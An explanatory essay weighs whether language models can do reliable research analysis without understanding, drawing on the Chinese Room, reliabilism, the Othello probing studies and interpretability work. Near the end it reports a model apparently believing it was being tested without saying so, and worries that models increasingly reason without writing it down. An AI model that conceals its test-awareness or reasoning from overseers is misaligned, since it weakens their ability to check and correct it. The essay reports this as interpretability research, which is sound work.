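# Whether language models can be reliable in research analysis without understanding

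## What understanding and reliability mean

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Researchers use such programs to label documents, write code, summarise literature and simulate survey respondents, and the practice has spread fast. By the count that Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) give in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, papers using generative AI at the annual meeting of the American Political Science Association rose from 10 in 2023 to more than 100 in 2024. Critics object that the programs do not understand what they write, and that nobody should trust an analysis whose author does not understand it. In steps, the argument runs:

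1. Language models do not understand.
2. Reliable analysis requires understanding.
3. So language models cannot be reliable analysts.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. They could argue that language models do understand, at least in the sense that matters for analysis. Or they could accept that the models understand nothing but argue that reliability doesn't require understanding, since people rely on thermometers, which don't understand anything either.

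Weaker versions of the argument are harder to refute. One is that only some analysis requires understanding. Sorting invoices by date seems not to, but working out what a grieving interviewee meant by a joke seems to. Another is that an analyst can get right answers without understanding while conditions stay normal, and needs understanding only to notice that a method has stopped working. For example, a student who has learnt by rote to compare two averages will do it correctly until given data in which the sickest patients' values are missing. A critic who holds only this last view can accept a model's results on familiar material but has serious doubts about its results on anything new.

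### Language models and agents

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, developers adjust the values used in the arithmetic until the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next in a very large body of text. They usually then train it further to answer questions, reason in steps and use tools.

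An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. When a researcher asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, an agent may write a program to load the trial data, run it, read the error message, correct the mistake, fit a statistical model and decide from the output whether to fit another. The written record of these steps is its trace. Small error rates add up over a long trace. If each of twenty steps has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent and uncorrected, all twenty steps are right only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). An agent that finds and repairs its own mistakes will do much better, so the success rate of a single step is a poor predictor of whether the whole analysis will be right.

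### Four senses of understanding

Participants in this debate don't share a definition of understanding. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a machine may have it under one definition and lack it under another. It helps to distinguish four senses of the term.

Conscious understanding is the experience of grasping what something means. On a common reading of John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, the man in the room lacks it. Grounded understanding is a connection between words and the things they are about, through perception, action or social practice. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have argued that no system can acquire it from text alone. Functional understanding is the ability to use a concept correctly across varied and new situations, regardless of the internal process that produces this ability. Scientific understanding means grasping why a result holds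 and what would change it.

In the philosopher Henk de Regt's influential account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the observations, does not contradict itself and rests on an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists who can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, a physicist who understands gases knows without calculating that pressure will build up in a sealed can in a fire. Intelligibility therefore depends on who is using the theory, and the deciding factor is their skills, according to the review of de Regt's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

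Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), including de Regt, turned this account into a scheme for testing both people and machines in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees, and they grade it by the questions someone can answer. What-questions ask for facts, such as the charge of the electron. Why-questions ask for explanations, such as why one patient got better and another did not. What-if questions ask how things would have gone under other circumstances. These are the most demanding, because answering them takes a good explanation and a sense of where it applies. Barman and colleagues point out that teachers judge a student's understanding by setting exams and rarely by looking at its inner workings. Critics who think understanding must be conscious or grounded will not accept the scheme, because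 it makes scientific understanding a special case of functional understanding.

A language model can choose actions that work without correctly explaining why, and it can also diagnose a problem correctly without fixing it. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found both patterns when giving language models two engineering tasks. One was to optimise a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and the other was to tune the settings that govern how a machine-learning model trains. The tasks differ in how much the available measurements reveal about the causes at work. When the measurements left the causes largely hidden, the models often acted successfully but gave the wrong reason, and their success rate for acting was 31 percentage points higher than for explaining. When the measurements revealed the causes, the models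 tended to diagnose the problem correctly and then fail to fix it, and explaining was ahead by 30 points. The explanations read equally well in both cases. Two tasks are limited evidence, and the confidence interval around the total swing of 61 points runs from 33 to 91.

These distinctions matter because the argument works only if *understand* keeps the same sense throughout. Many people find it obvious that models lack conscious understanding, but it is hard to see why adding up a column correctly should require consciousness. Analysis requires functional understanding almost by definition, since an analyst who cannot apply the idea of a control group to a new study will not analyse the study well, but whether models lack such understanding has to be tested. The critic's two premises are most likely to both be true if *understand* means scientific understanding, since it is at least plausible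 that models often lack it and that good analysis often needs it.

Even scientific understanding differs from getting results right. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment. Scientists would use it but remain unsatisfied, because they would want to grasp how the predictions come about. Krenn and colleagues see AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, in the same way, as a great advance in prediction that did not directly add to understanding. It is reasonable for scientists to want more than correct answers, but the oracle would still be reliable, since its answers are by hypothesis always correct.

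### The parts of reliability

A method is reliable when it produces correct results at a known, high rate over a stated range of tasks and conditions. Knowing the rate and stating the range matter as much as the rate being high, so a single accuracy figure meets only part of this definition.

Accuracy is the share of results that are correct, and repeatability is getting the same result when one asks again. A kitchen scale that always reads 200 grams too heavy is repeatable but inaccurate. Asking a language model the same question several times and taking the majority answer helps only if its errors vary between runs. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time. If its errors fall at random on each run, taking the majority of three answers raises its accuracy to about 99.3%. If it makes the same mistakes on every run, the three answers agree and its accuracy stays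 at 95%. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

Stability means giving the same conclusion when only irrelevant features of a request change. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, treat it as a mark of integrity, which they consider alongside intelligence, the capacity to reach correct conclusions. They distinguish stability from statistical robustness. A robustness check varies choices on which competent analysts may differ, such as which control variables to include, and the estimate may legitimately change. A stability test keeps the data, the question and the assumptions fixed and changes only something irrelevant, such as a hint about the result the client hopes for. The hint has no bearing on the truth, so it should not change the conclusion.

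Whether or not analysis requires understanding, understanding a subject evidently does not guarantee that two analysts will agree. Allen and Peterson cite a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimates, expressed as odds ratios, ran from 0.89 to 2.93, or from a slight decrease in the odds to nearly a tripling. Neither expertise nor prior belief explained the spread. Some of it may reflect honest uncertainty, since nobody knows the true answer.

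The remaining part of reliability is predictable failure, which means knowing in advance where the errors will fall. Suppose a model reads 1,000 patient records, 500 from people who took a drug and 500 from people who did not, and 100 people in each group had headaches. The model misses 50 of the 200 headache cases and classifies the other 950 records correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. A researcher's conclusion about the drug depends on which 50 cases the model missed.

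| Where the 50 missed cases fall | Headaches counted with the drug | Headaches counted without it | Apparent effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in each group | 75 of 500 (15%) | 75 of 500 (15%) | None |
| All among people who took the drug | 50 of 500 (10%) | 100 of 500 (20%) | Halves headaches |
| All among people who did not | 100 of 500 (20%) | 50 of 500 (10%) | Doubles headaches |

The drug does nothing in any of the three rows. If the researcher knows that the model fails only on handwritten notes, and 80 of the records are handwritten, rereading those 80 puts everything right. If nobody knows where the errors lie, finding them all means rereading the whole pile, and the model has saved no work. (A random sample of hand-checked records can correct the totals without locating every error, under conditions that econometricians have worked out.)

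### Trusting what does not understand

The case for reliable analysis without understanding can draw on process reliabilism, a respectable theory of justification. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) asked what separates the beliefs that people count as justified from those they do not. Guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation are often wrong, while perception, memory and good reasoning tend to produce true beliefs. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who sees a mountain goat at 30 yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses one far off. The process does not have to be perfect, and the believer does not have to know what makes the belief justified.

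Reliabilism does not require the process that produces a belief to understand anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), David Armstrong in 1973 likened a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. But Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only processes inside the believer's nervous system, so the theory has to be extended to cover reliance on machines.

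Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, supplied one for computer simulations. A simulation of an epidemic runs through more steps than any person could inspect, a condition that philosophers call epistemic opacity. If justification meant surveying every step, nobody could justifiably believe the result. On the view that Durán and Formanek call computational reliabilism, researchers may believe it if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, and the evidence for that comes from outside the computation. They name four sources:

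- Verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one following individuals and the other populations, agreed closely on when infections would peak, while their estimates of how many people would fall ill differed by 5 to 10%.
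- The track record of similar programs, failures included.
- Expert knowledge, which goes into the assumptions and sets the range of results that a researcher should find credible.

Of these sources, expert judgement alone is weaker than verification and validation because it can be idiosyncratic, whereas they rest on mathematics and measurement. Durán and Formanek suggest that much of their account extends to other uses of computers, provided suitable methods of this sort exist for those uses.

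A well-known objection to reliabilism comes from Laurence BonJour, who imagined a man named Norman with a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour's intuition is that this belief is unjustified, even though its source is reliable. A researcher who copies out a model's answers with no evidence of how often they are right is in much the same position. Durán and Formanek avoid the problem by departing from Goldman. They allow a researcher to rely on a simulation without following its every step, but only if the researcher can give reasons for trusting the tests used to show that it is reliable. They leave open where that chain of reasons ends.

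The generality problem, which Goldman raised against his own theory, is that any process belongs to many types, each with its own success rate. An answer could be attributed to "a language model", to "this version of this model reading English news stories", or to "this model with this prompt reading this story". The broadest type's success rate averages over too many different models and tasks, while the narrowest type has only one instance, so its success rate is either 0 or 100%. Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose the right level of generality. A researcher can at least insist that the accuracy figure comes from the kind of task the model will be used for.

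Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies computational reliabilism to machine learning, using the microscope as a model. People trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, trained observers look through it, and other scientists can dispute what those observers saw. A high accuracy score cannot replace these grounds for trust. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals, and measured about 95% accuracy. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had found some real regularity in the original photographs. Durán still denies that this evidence could justify calling anyone a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, which facial measurements do not capture. Reliability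 may also vary from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success with cancer patients in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its output matched the judgement of local doctors.

The face classifier example shows a limit to what we can conclude from the comparison with instruments. People needed some understanding of what a criminal is to see that the score did not mean what Wu and Zhang thought. Computational reliabilism requires a good deal of understanding from the people who choose the task, design the test and interpret the result, even though it does not require the machine to understand.

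### Whether testing can replace a theory

A critic may answer that we have a theory of how a thermometer works but not of how a language model does. Physics explains why mercury expands with heat, and also that it freezes at about −39 °C, so a user knows in advance where the instrument will fail. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that most scientific instruments rely on transparent and well-understood computations, unlike machine learning algorithms. Comparing these algorithms to human witnesses does not help much either, since nobody can hold an algorithm to account for its testimony. Argyle and colleagues, who favour the use of language models, concede that these have neither the carefully bounded properties of a statistical model nor the well-defined inputs, outputs and objectives of ordinary machine learning.

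They reply that researchers can use testing to find out what no theory tells them. Researchers should state which conclusion the model's output is supposed to support, then establish the conditions under which it does so. The resulting justification is narrow. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adopts a definition in which a process's reliability gives a user reasons to act on its outputs for a particular task, and further evidence can defeat those reasons. For the same reason, when a model fails, Argyle and colleagues want researchers to report the model, date, interface, settings and exact prompt they used. They also warn against reading too much into the failure, since the cause may lie in language models generally, in this model alone, in training that makes it refuse or distort certain requests, or in a badly written prompt. A single success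 shows that a model can do a task, but not that it does so reliably.

The best argument that testing cannot be enough comes from Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). A doctor asks a model about a perplexing patient, knowing that the model scores 95% on a benchmark of medical diagnosis. Suppose, for illustration, that the benchmark has 900 ordinary cases, of which the model gets 99% right, and 100 rare ones, of which it gets 59% right. The doctor is asking because the patient is unusual, so the relevant figure is 59%. Queloz and Beckmann think the doctor can't look up the model's record on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, and the doctor doesn't know that yet. The doctor therefore needs some assurance that the process behind the answer follows the causes of disease rather than superficial cues. They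 argue that asking for this assurance amounts to asking whether the model understands, whatever we call it.

Some research has begun to provide this kind of assurance. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps by which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a question about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. The model proposed asking about visual disturbances, and it reached this answer through an internal representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the model instead proposed asking about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system. This is good evidence that the model used the right kind of process for that one answer. Queloz and Beckmann add that a model's output usually comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A good explanation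 from a person is a fair sign that they can also predict and diagnose well, but it is risky to infer the same about a model, as Chacón Sartori's experiments also suggest.

The argument is strong for the single unusual case and much weaker for bulk work. A researcher with 50,000 newspaper articles to label needs to know the rate and pattern of errors across the collection, not whether each label is correct. A random sample can be used to estimate both, without anyone having to judge which articles resemble which. The doctor can't do this with only one patient. But sampling requires correct answers to score the model against. If experts agree on the right labels, a few hundred hand-checked articles will show how far to trust the rest. If they disagree, as they often do about the meaning of an interview, there is no error rate to estimate, and testing cannot establish a range in which the model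 is reliable.

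## Whether language models understand: the arguments

When nobody can score a model's answers, a researcher might still use arguments about what language models are to decide whether to trust the answers. The main arguments concern different senses of understanding, and some of these arguments give no reason to expect mistakes.

### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument is decades older than language models. Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't stated in the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked the claim that a program of this kind literally understands the story, a claim he called strong AI. He did not object to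 weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he recognises them only by their shapes. The people outside call what comes in stories and questions, and they call what he hands out answers. They can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, although he is doing everything that a computer running the program would do. In three steps, the argument is:

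1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols according to their shape.
2. Someone could follow any such rules perfectly without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

Searle regards the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allows that some other material with the same causal powers might think too.

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, responded that two processes could share one body, like Jekyll and Hyde. The man following the rules (Hyde) understands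 no Chinese, but the process he carries out (Jekyll) may understand it, provided that it meets the other conditions for understanding. Searle's paper already rejects a similar idea. He thinks the only reason to credit the process with understanding is that it gives the right answers, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. By that standard, a stomach might understand things, since one can describe digestion as information processing too. Neither the man's ignorance nor the quality of the answers shows whether the process understands Chinese.

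The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, which connects its symbols to the world. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he hands out move the legs. He doesn't know this and just follows his rules. In his view the robot understands nothing either. An agent that runs laboratory instruments and receives their readings as tokens would be in the same position. The robot reply works better as an account of grounded understanding, which only requires that symbols connect with things in the right way.

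### Whether the room gives reason to expect errors

Searle argues that the man in the room lacks intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something, though he is commonly read as saying that the man lacks conscious understanding. His answer to the robot reply shows that he does not think cameras and motors would supply intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language without really understanding it, from a broad one, that the mind is not a computational system. Only the narrow conclusion matters for analysis.

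Even if the conclusion of Searle's Chinese room argument is true, nobody can infer from it that a language model will make mistakes, because the thought experiment stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle himself lists his adding machine among the things that understand nothing, yet people rely on adding machines to do their accounts.

In Searle's case, people outside can't tell the man's answers from a native speaker's, so his program has to reproduce a native speaker's behaviour, including noticing absurd answers. Someone who objects that the man couldn't spot a misprint in the rule book is therefore describing a different case. If the book told him to write that Paris is the capital of Spain and he copied it out, people outside could tell him from a Chinese speaker, who would stop.

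Searle's argument is compatible with any level of accuracy, including a low one, so it doesn't show that language models can be reliable. It supposes that a perfect program exists, which is no evidence that a real program comes close. A program could also pass for a native speaker of Chinese and still analyse a clinical trial badly, as plenty of native speakers would.

Searle's conclusion also affects what a researcher can infer from a few good answers. When a student solves three regression problems and explains them well, her teacher expects her to solve a fourth because the teacher thinks she understands regression. Searle accepts that people would attribute a mind to a robot that behaved like a person in a wide enough range of situations, but he thinks they would stop if they learned that a program explained the behaviour. A researcher who agrees with Searle can't use the teacher's reason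 to trust a model's next answer, though the Chinese Room argument gives her no reason to distrust it either. She could instead test the model on a random sample of similar problems.

### The octopus and the parrot

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained on form alone, which means text without the things and intentions behind it, has no way to learn meaning. Their argument concerns grounded understanding, and it does predict errors. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands but is very good at finding statistical patterns, taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and begins to answer in place of one of the speakers. It handles small talk well. But when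 the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks what to do with only some sticks to hand, the octopus can't work out a useful reply, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), summarizing the argument in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, write that the octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut, however expertly it used the word.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues summed up this view by calling language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model strings words together according to how probably they occur together, without reference to meaning. In its strongest form this is also a claim about functional understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the picture behind that claim, which starts from the simplest text predictors. These count how often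 each word follows a given run of words, and use the counts to complete "The best pet is a" with "dog" or "cat". If a language model were only a very large version of this, it would fail whenever a familiar-looking text called for an unfamiliar answer. For example, if a trial report used the usual phrases but the placebo group had done better, the model might summarise it as a success for the drug.

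The prediction about the bear has not held up well, since current models can give sensible advice in reply to such a message. Defenders of the octopus argument can say that this isn't a fair test, because the octopus heard two people talking, while a language model's training text includes a great deal of advice about bears. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the argument less useful as a guide to research, since the training text also covers much of that. Models would then make the predicted errors on questions unlike anything people have written about, and nobody can say in advance how different those questions must be.

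### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume, without showing, that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and a thing. Many words, such as *justice*, mean something without referring to any object, and people can think about an accordion the size of an aphid although none exists. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems to matter less than one would expect. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass, or stamps that exist only online, and everyone would still recognise them as stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something that someone pays for and attaches to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of *stamp* thus depends on those of *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*, so when credit cards became a form of payment, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

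Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. If it is right, a model that has learnt how stamps relate to letters and payments has part of the meaning of *stamp*, even if it has never seen one. Likewise, the octopus has part of the meaning of *coconut*, but not the part about appearance, much as people had only part of the meaning of *water* before anyone knew its chemical composition.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that a program could learn these relations from text, because people's concepts produced the text. Similarly, an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from records of the moon's position, because gravity produced the movements. Mathematical results also show that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from measurements of a single one over time. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Abdou and colleagues in which a model trained only on text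 recovered much of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close to each other. In work by Patel and Pavlick, a few examples that tied words to real cases were enough for language models to match their own structure to the real one. This makes the missing grounding look like a small gap.

Other philosophers give reference a larger role but deny that each speaker has to establish it alone. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that language models may inherit reference in the same way, because they are trained on what that community has written.

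Some supporters of the relational view acknowledge that it has a circularity problem, like a dictionary that defines every word by other words. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) holds that most meaning is relational, but follows the linguist Witold Mańczak in accepting that a few words must have their meanings from the start, like the axioms of a mathematical theory. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even inferentialism, the theory that a word's meaning lies in the inferences it permits, needs some interaction with the world, such as pointing at a cat and saying "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill don't deny that reference matters for some concepts. The dispute has narrowed to how much a system lacks if it has the relations between words but few links to the world. It has also become less pressing, because many current models learn from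 images as well as text, and agents can act and observe the results.

Some errors in analysis may look like evidence for the octopus argument but come from missing information. Suppose that a hospital's records show a surge of admissions at midnight because the software fills in midnight whenever a clerk leaves the time blank. With only the file, a model or a human analyst may report the surge as real. The analyst would find out the truth by asking a clerk. Researchers can test the octopus argument by telling the model about the clerks and the software. If Bender and Koller are right, it still shouldn't be able to work out what this implies for the data, except where its training text contained something similar.

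### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett called doing something well without understanding it "competence without comprehension." Termites build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan of the mound, and a computer does arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett thought that a large enough collection of competences amounts to comprehension, and that most people are wrong to assume that comprehension comes first and produces competence. In his view, comprehension therefore comes in degrees, and there is no point at which real comprehension suddenly appears.

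Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English fully, French less well, German less well still, and Chinese not at all. But he thinks a computer's understanding, like his car's, is zero. Searle and Dennett disagree about which sense of "understanding" matters. Dennett's account concerns functional understanding, and someone can accept it while agreeing with Searle that no experience accompanies the competence.

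Dennett's view directly challenges the premise that reliable analysis requires understanding, and Borchmann makes the same challenge with examples closer to research. Nobody asks whether a calculator understands what "1 + 2" truly means before using it, or rejects the output of theorem-proving software because it can't grasp the philosophical basis of set theory. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with thermometers, since nobody has a theory of where a language model will fail. Competence from training, like competence from evolution, isn't guaranteed outside the conditions that shaped it. Natural selection tested termites only where their ancestors lived. If language models are competent without comprehension, one should expect good results on familiar kinds of work and uncertain results elsewhere, as the more moderate critics also say.

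These arguments left researchers about evenly divided. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer described the field as split in their 2023 survey of the debate. In a 2022 poll, also reported in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The question was about what is possible, and the poll predates ChatGPT. The same overview reports Ellie Pavlick's suggestion that the way forward is to study the representations inside models, since thought experiments alone won't settle whether these have the right structure.

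### What researchers have found inside models

Beckmann and Queloz use work of this kind to replace the question of whether models understand with three narrower ones. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three tiers of understanding by what a model connects.

| Tier | What the model connects | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions of one thing | An internal representation that responds to all the descriptions, responds most strongly only to that thing, and changes the output when researchers alter it |
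| State-of-the-world understanding | Concepts, to form facts, which the model may update as things change | A record of the facts that researchers can read from the model's activity, and outputs that follow the record when they alter it |
| Principled understanding | Facts, through a rule that covers them all | Correct answers on new cases, and an identifiable mechanism that computes them |

All three are forms of functional understanding, although under the table's criteria good behaviour must also come from the right sort of mechanism. The top tier comes close to scientific understanding.

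Templeton and colleagues provided evidence for the lowest tier in 2024, when they found a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, indirect descriptions of it, text about it in several languages, and photographs of it. It was most active only when the bridge was the topic, so it didn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. The researchers then forced its activity to ten times the normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, so the representation evidently helped produce the model's answers.

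### The Othello experiments

The best-known evidence for the middle tier comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of past moves does not directly show which player holds which square.

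Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learnt to produce legal moves almost every time, even in games that began with an opening move they had excluded from its training data. A quarter of all possible games begin with that move, and the model could not have produced legal moves in them just by memorising games.

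The researchers then looked for the board inside the model. They recorded its internal activity during games and trained a second program, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Simple probes, which can only draw a straight dividing line between cases, did badly. More complex probes had an error rate as low as 1.7%. A sceptic could reply that the board was in the model only in the way that jet streams are in a climate model. They emerge from the calculation and an expert can find them in the output, but nobody would say that the climate model understands them. Neel Nanda and colleagues weakened this objection by training simple probes to predict whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. These probes were almost perfectly accurate on every square. The model had stored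 the board in a simple format that the first team had not looked for.

Both teams also altered the model's record of the board. Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc, and Nanda and colleagues erased one, while the list of moves stayed the same. The model then offered moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one. This is the most important result, because it shows that the model used its record of the board to choose moves. This program, at least, learned more than surface patterns, contrary to the claim that a program trained to predict text cannot.

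Such programs may not always keep track of the situation they are dealing with. Nanda and colleagues found that the Othello model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when few squares are left and a rough rule works nearly as well. Lin and colleagues later found many such rules in the same model. Some of its neurons track how late in the game it is and favour squares at the edge, where late moves often fall. Othello is also a closed world with fixed rules and no hidden information. Researchers who trained a similar model on planetary orbits got accurate predictions but found no sign that these relied on Newton's law of gravitation.

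### Rules and circuits

The clearest evidence for the top tier is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to do addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13. At first the network got all its training examples right but did badly on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new examples rose sharply to nearly 100%.

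By examining the network and switching parts of it off, the researchers found out how it worked. It treats each number as a position on a circle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is in effect a sum of cosines:

score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *k* is how many times faster than the basic clock a given circle turns. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer, but on any single circle some wrong answers score almost as high. For 55 + 71 with *k* = 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998. With *k* = 20, 12 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Because 13 scores highest on every circle, the network can single it out by combining five of them. Nobody had taught the network this method. It had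 replaced a list of cases with a rule that covers them all, which is what Beckmann and Queloz mean by principled understanding.

Large language models are harder to examine. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which works on one prompt at a time. It identifies the representations active in the model, maps which ones strengthen or weaken others as the model produces its answer, and checks the map by suppressing some of them. The example of the pregnant woman with high blood pressure came from this work. In another example, Claude 3.5 calculated 36 + 59 by several routes at once. One put the total at around 92 and another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the number that best fits both is 95. When the model completed the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route strengthened representations of sports in general, while another started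 from the name, strengthened basketball and weakened the alternatives.

### Mixed mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models can have all three kinds of understanding, but that this is a weaker basis for trust than it would be in a person, because a model's parallel mechanisms vary in quality. They call these mechanisms a "motley mix" of general rules, memorised passages and shortcuts, with little to control which of them prevails. People use shortcuts too, but they can notice this and apply a principle instead. A model may contain the right principle and still answer mostly from a shortcut, and users can't tell from its past success which of the two produced it.

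This account, unlike Searle's, predicts a particular error. Researchers found that language models have a mechanism that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but that other mechanisms, which respond to how believable the content is, can overwhelm it. A model is less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that all apples are fruits. In research, a model would then be more likely to reject a surprising result that follows from the data than an expected one that does. But people have the same bias, and Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that larger models resemble people more closely in this respect. So the bias can't show that models lack something human analysts have.

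Some evidence suggests that different kinds of work depend on different mechanisms. Merullo and colleagues separated the parts of a model that matter a little for many inputs from those that matter a lot for a few. When they removed the specialised parts, the model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that an analyst should give a model the documents it needs rather than rely on its memory, although it doesn't show that the remaining mechanisms are reliable.

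### How much of a model anyone can read

A full description of a model's mechanisms would let researchers see whether a given conclusion came from a principle or a shortcut, but they don't have one. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into components that people can interpret. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned more towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is a concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading what models write, because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains.

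Some researchers are more hopeful. One long-standing obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as a sign that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they misread the evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models, though he presents this as a working hypothesis. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact.

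Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words, and another to reconstruct the state from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed that it was being tested and did not say so. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings by other means. These tools could give a researcher useful clues about how a model reached a conclusion about a dataset, but they cannot yet guarantee that it used a sound method.

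## Tests of whether models can use what they can state

Researchers who can't determine a model's method from its internal activity can still test the model. Developers report scores on school exams, medical questions and mathematics competitions, and many readers take a high score as a sign of understanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked under what conditions a test designed for people can also show that a model understands.

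### Why exams work for people

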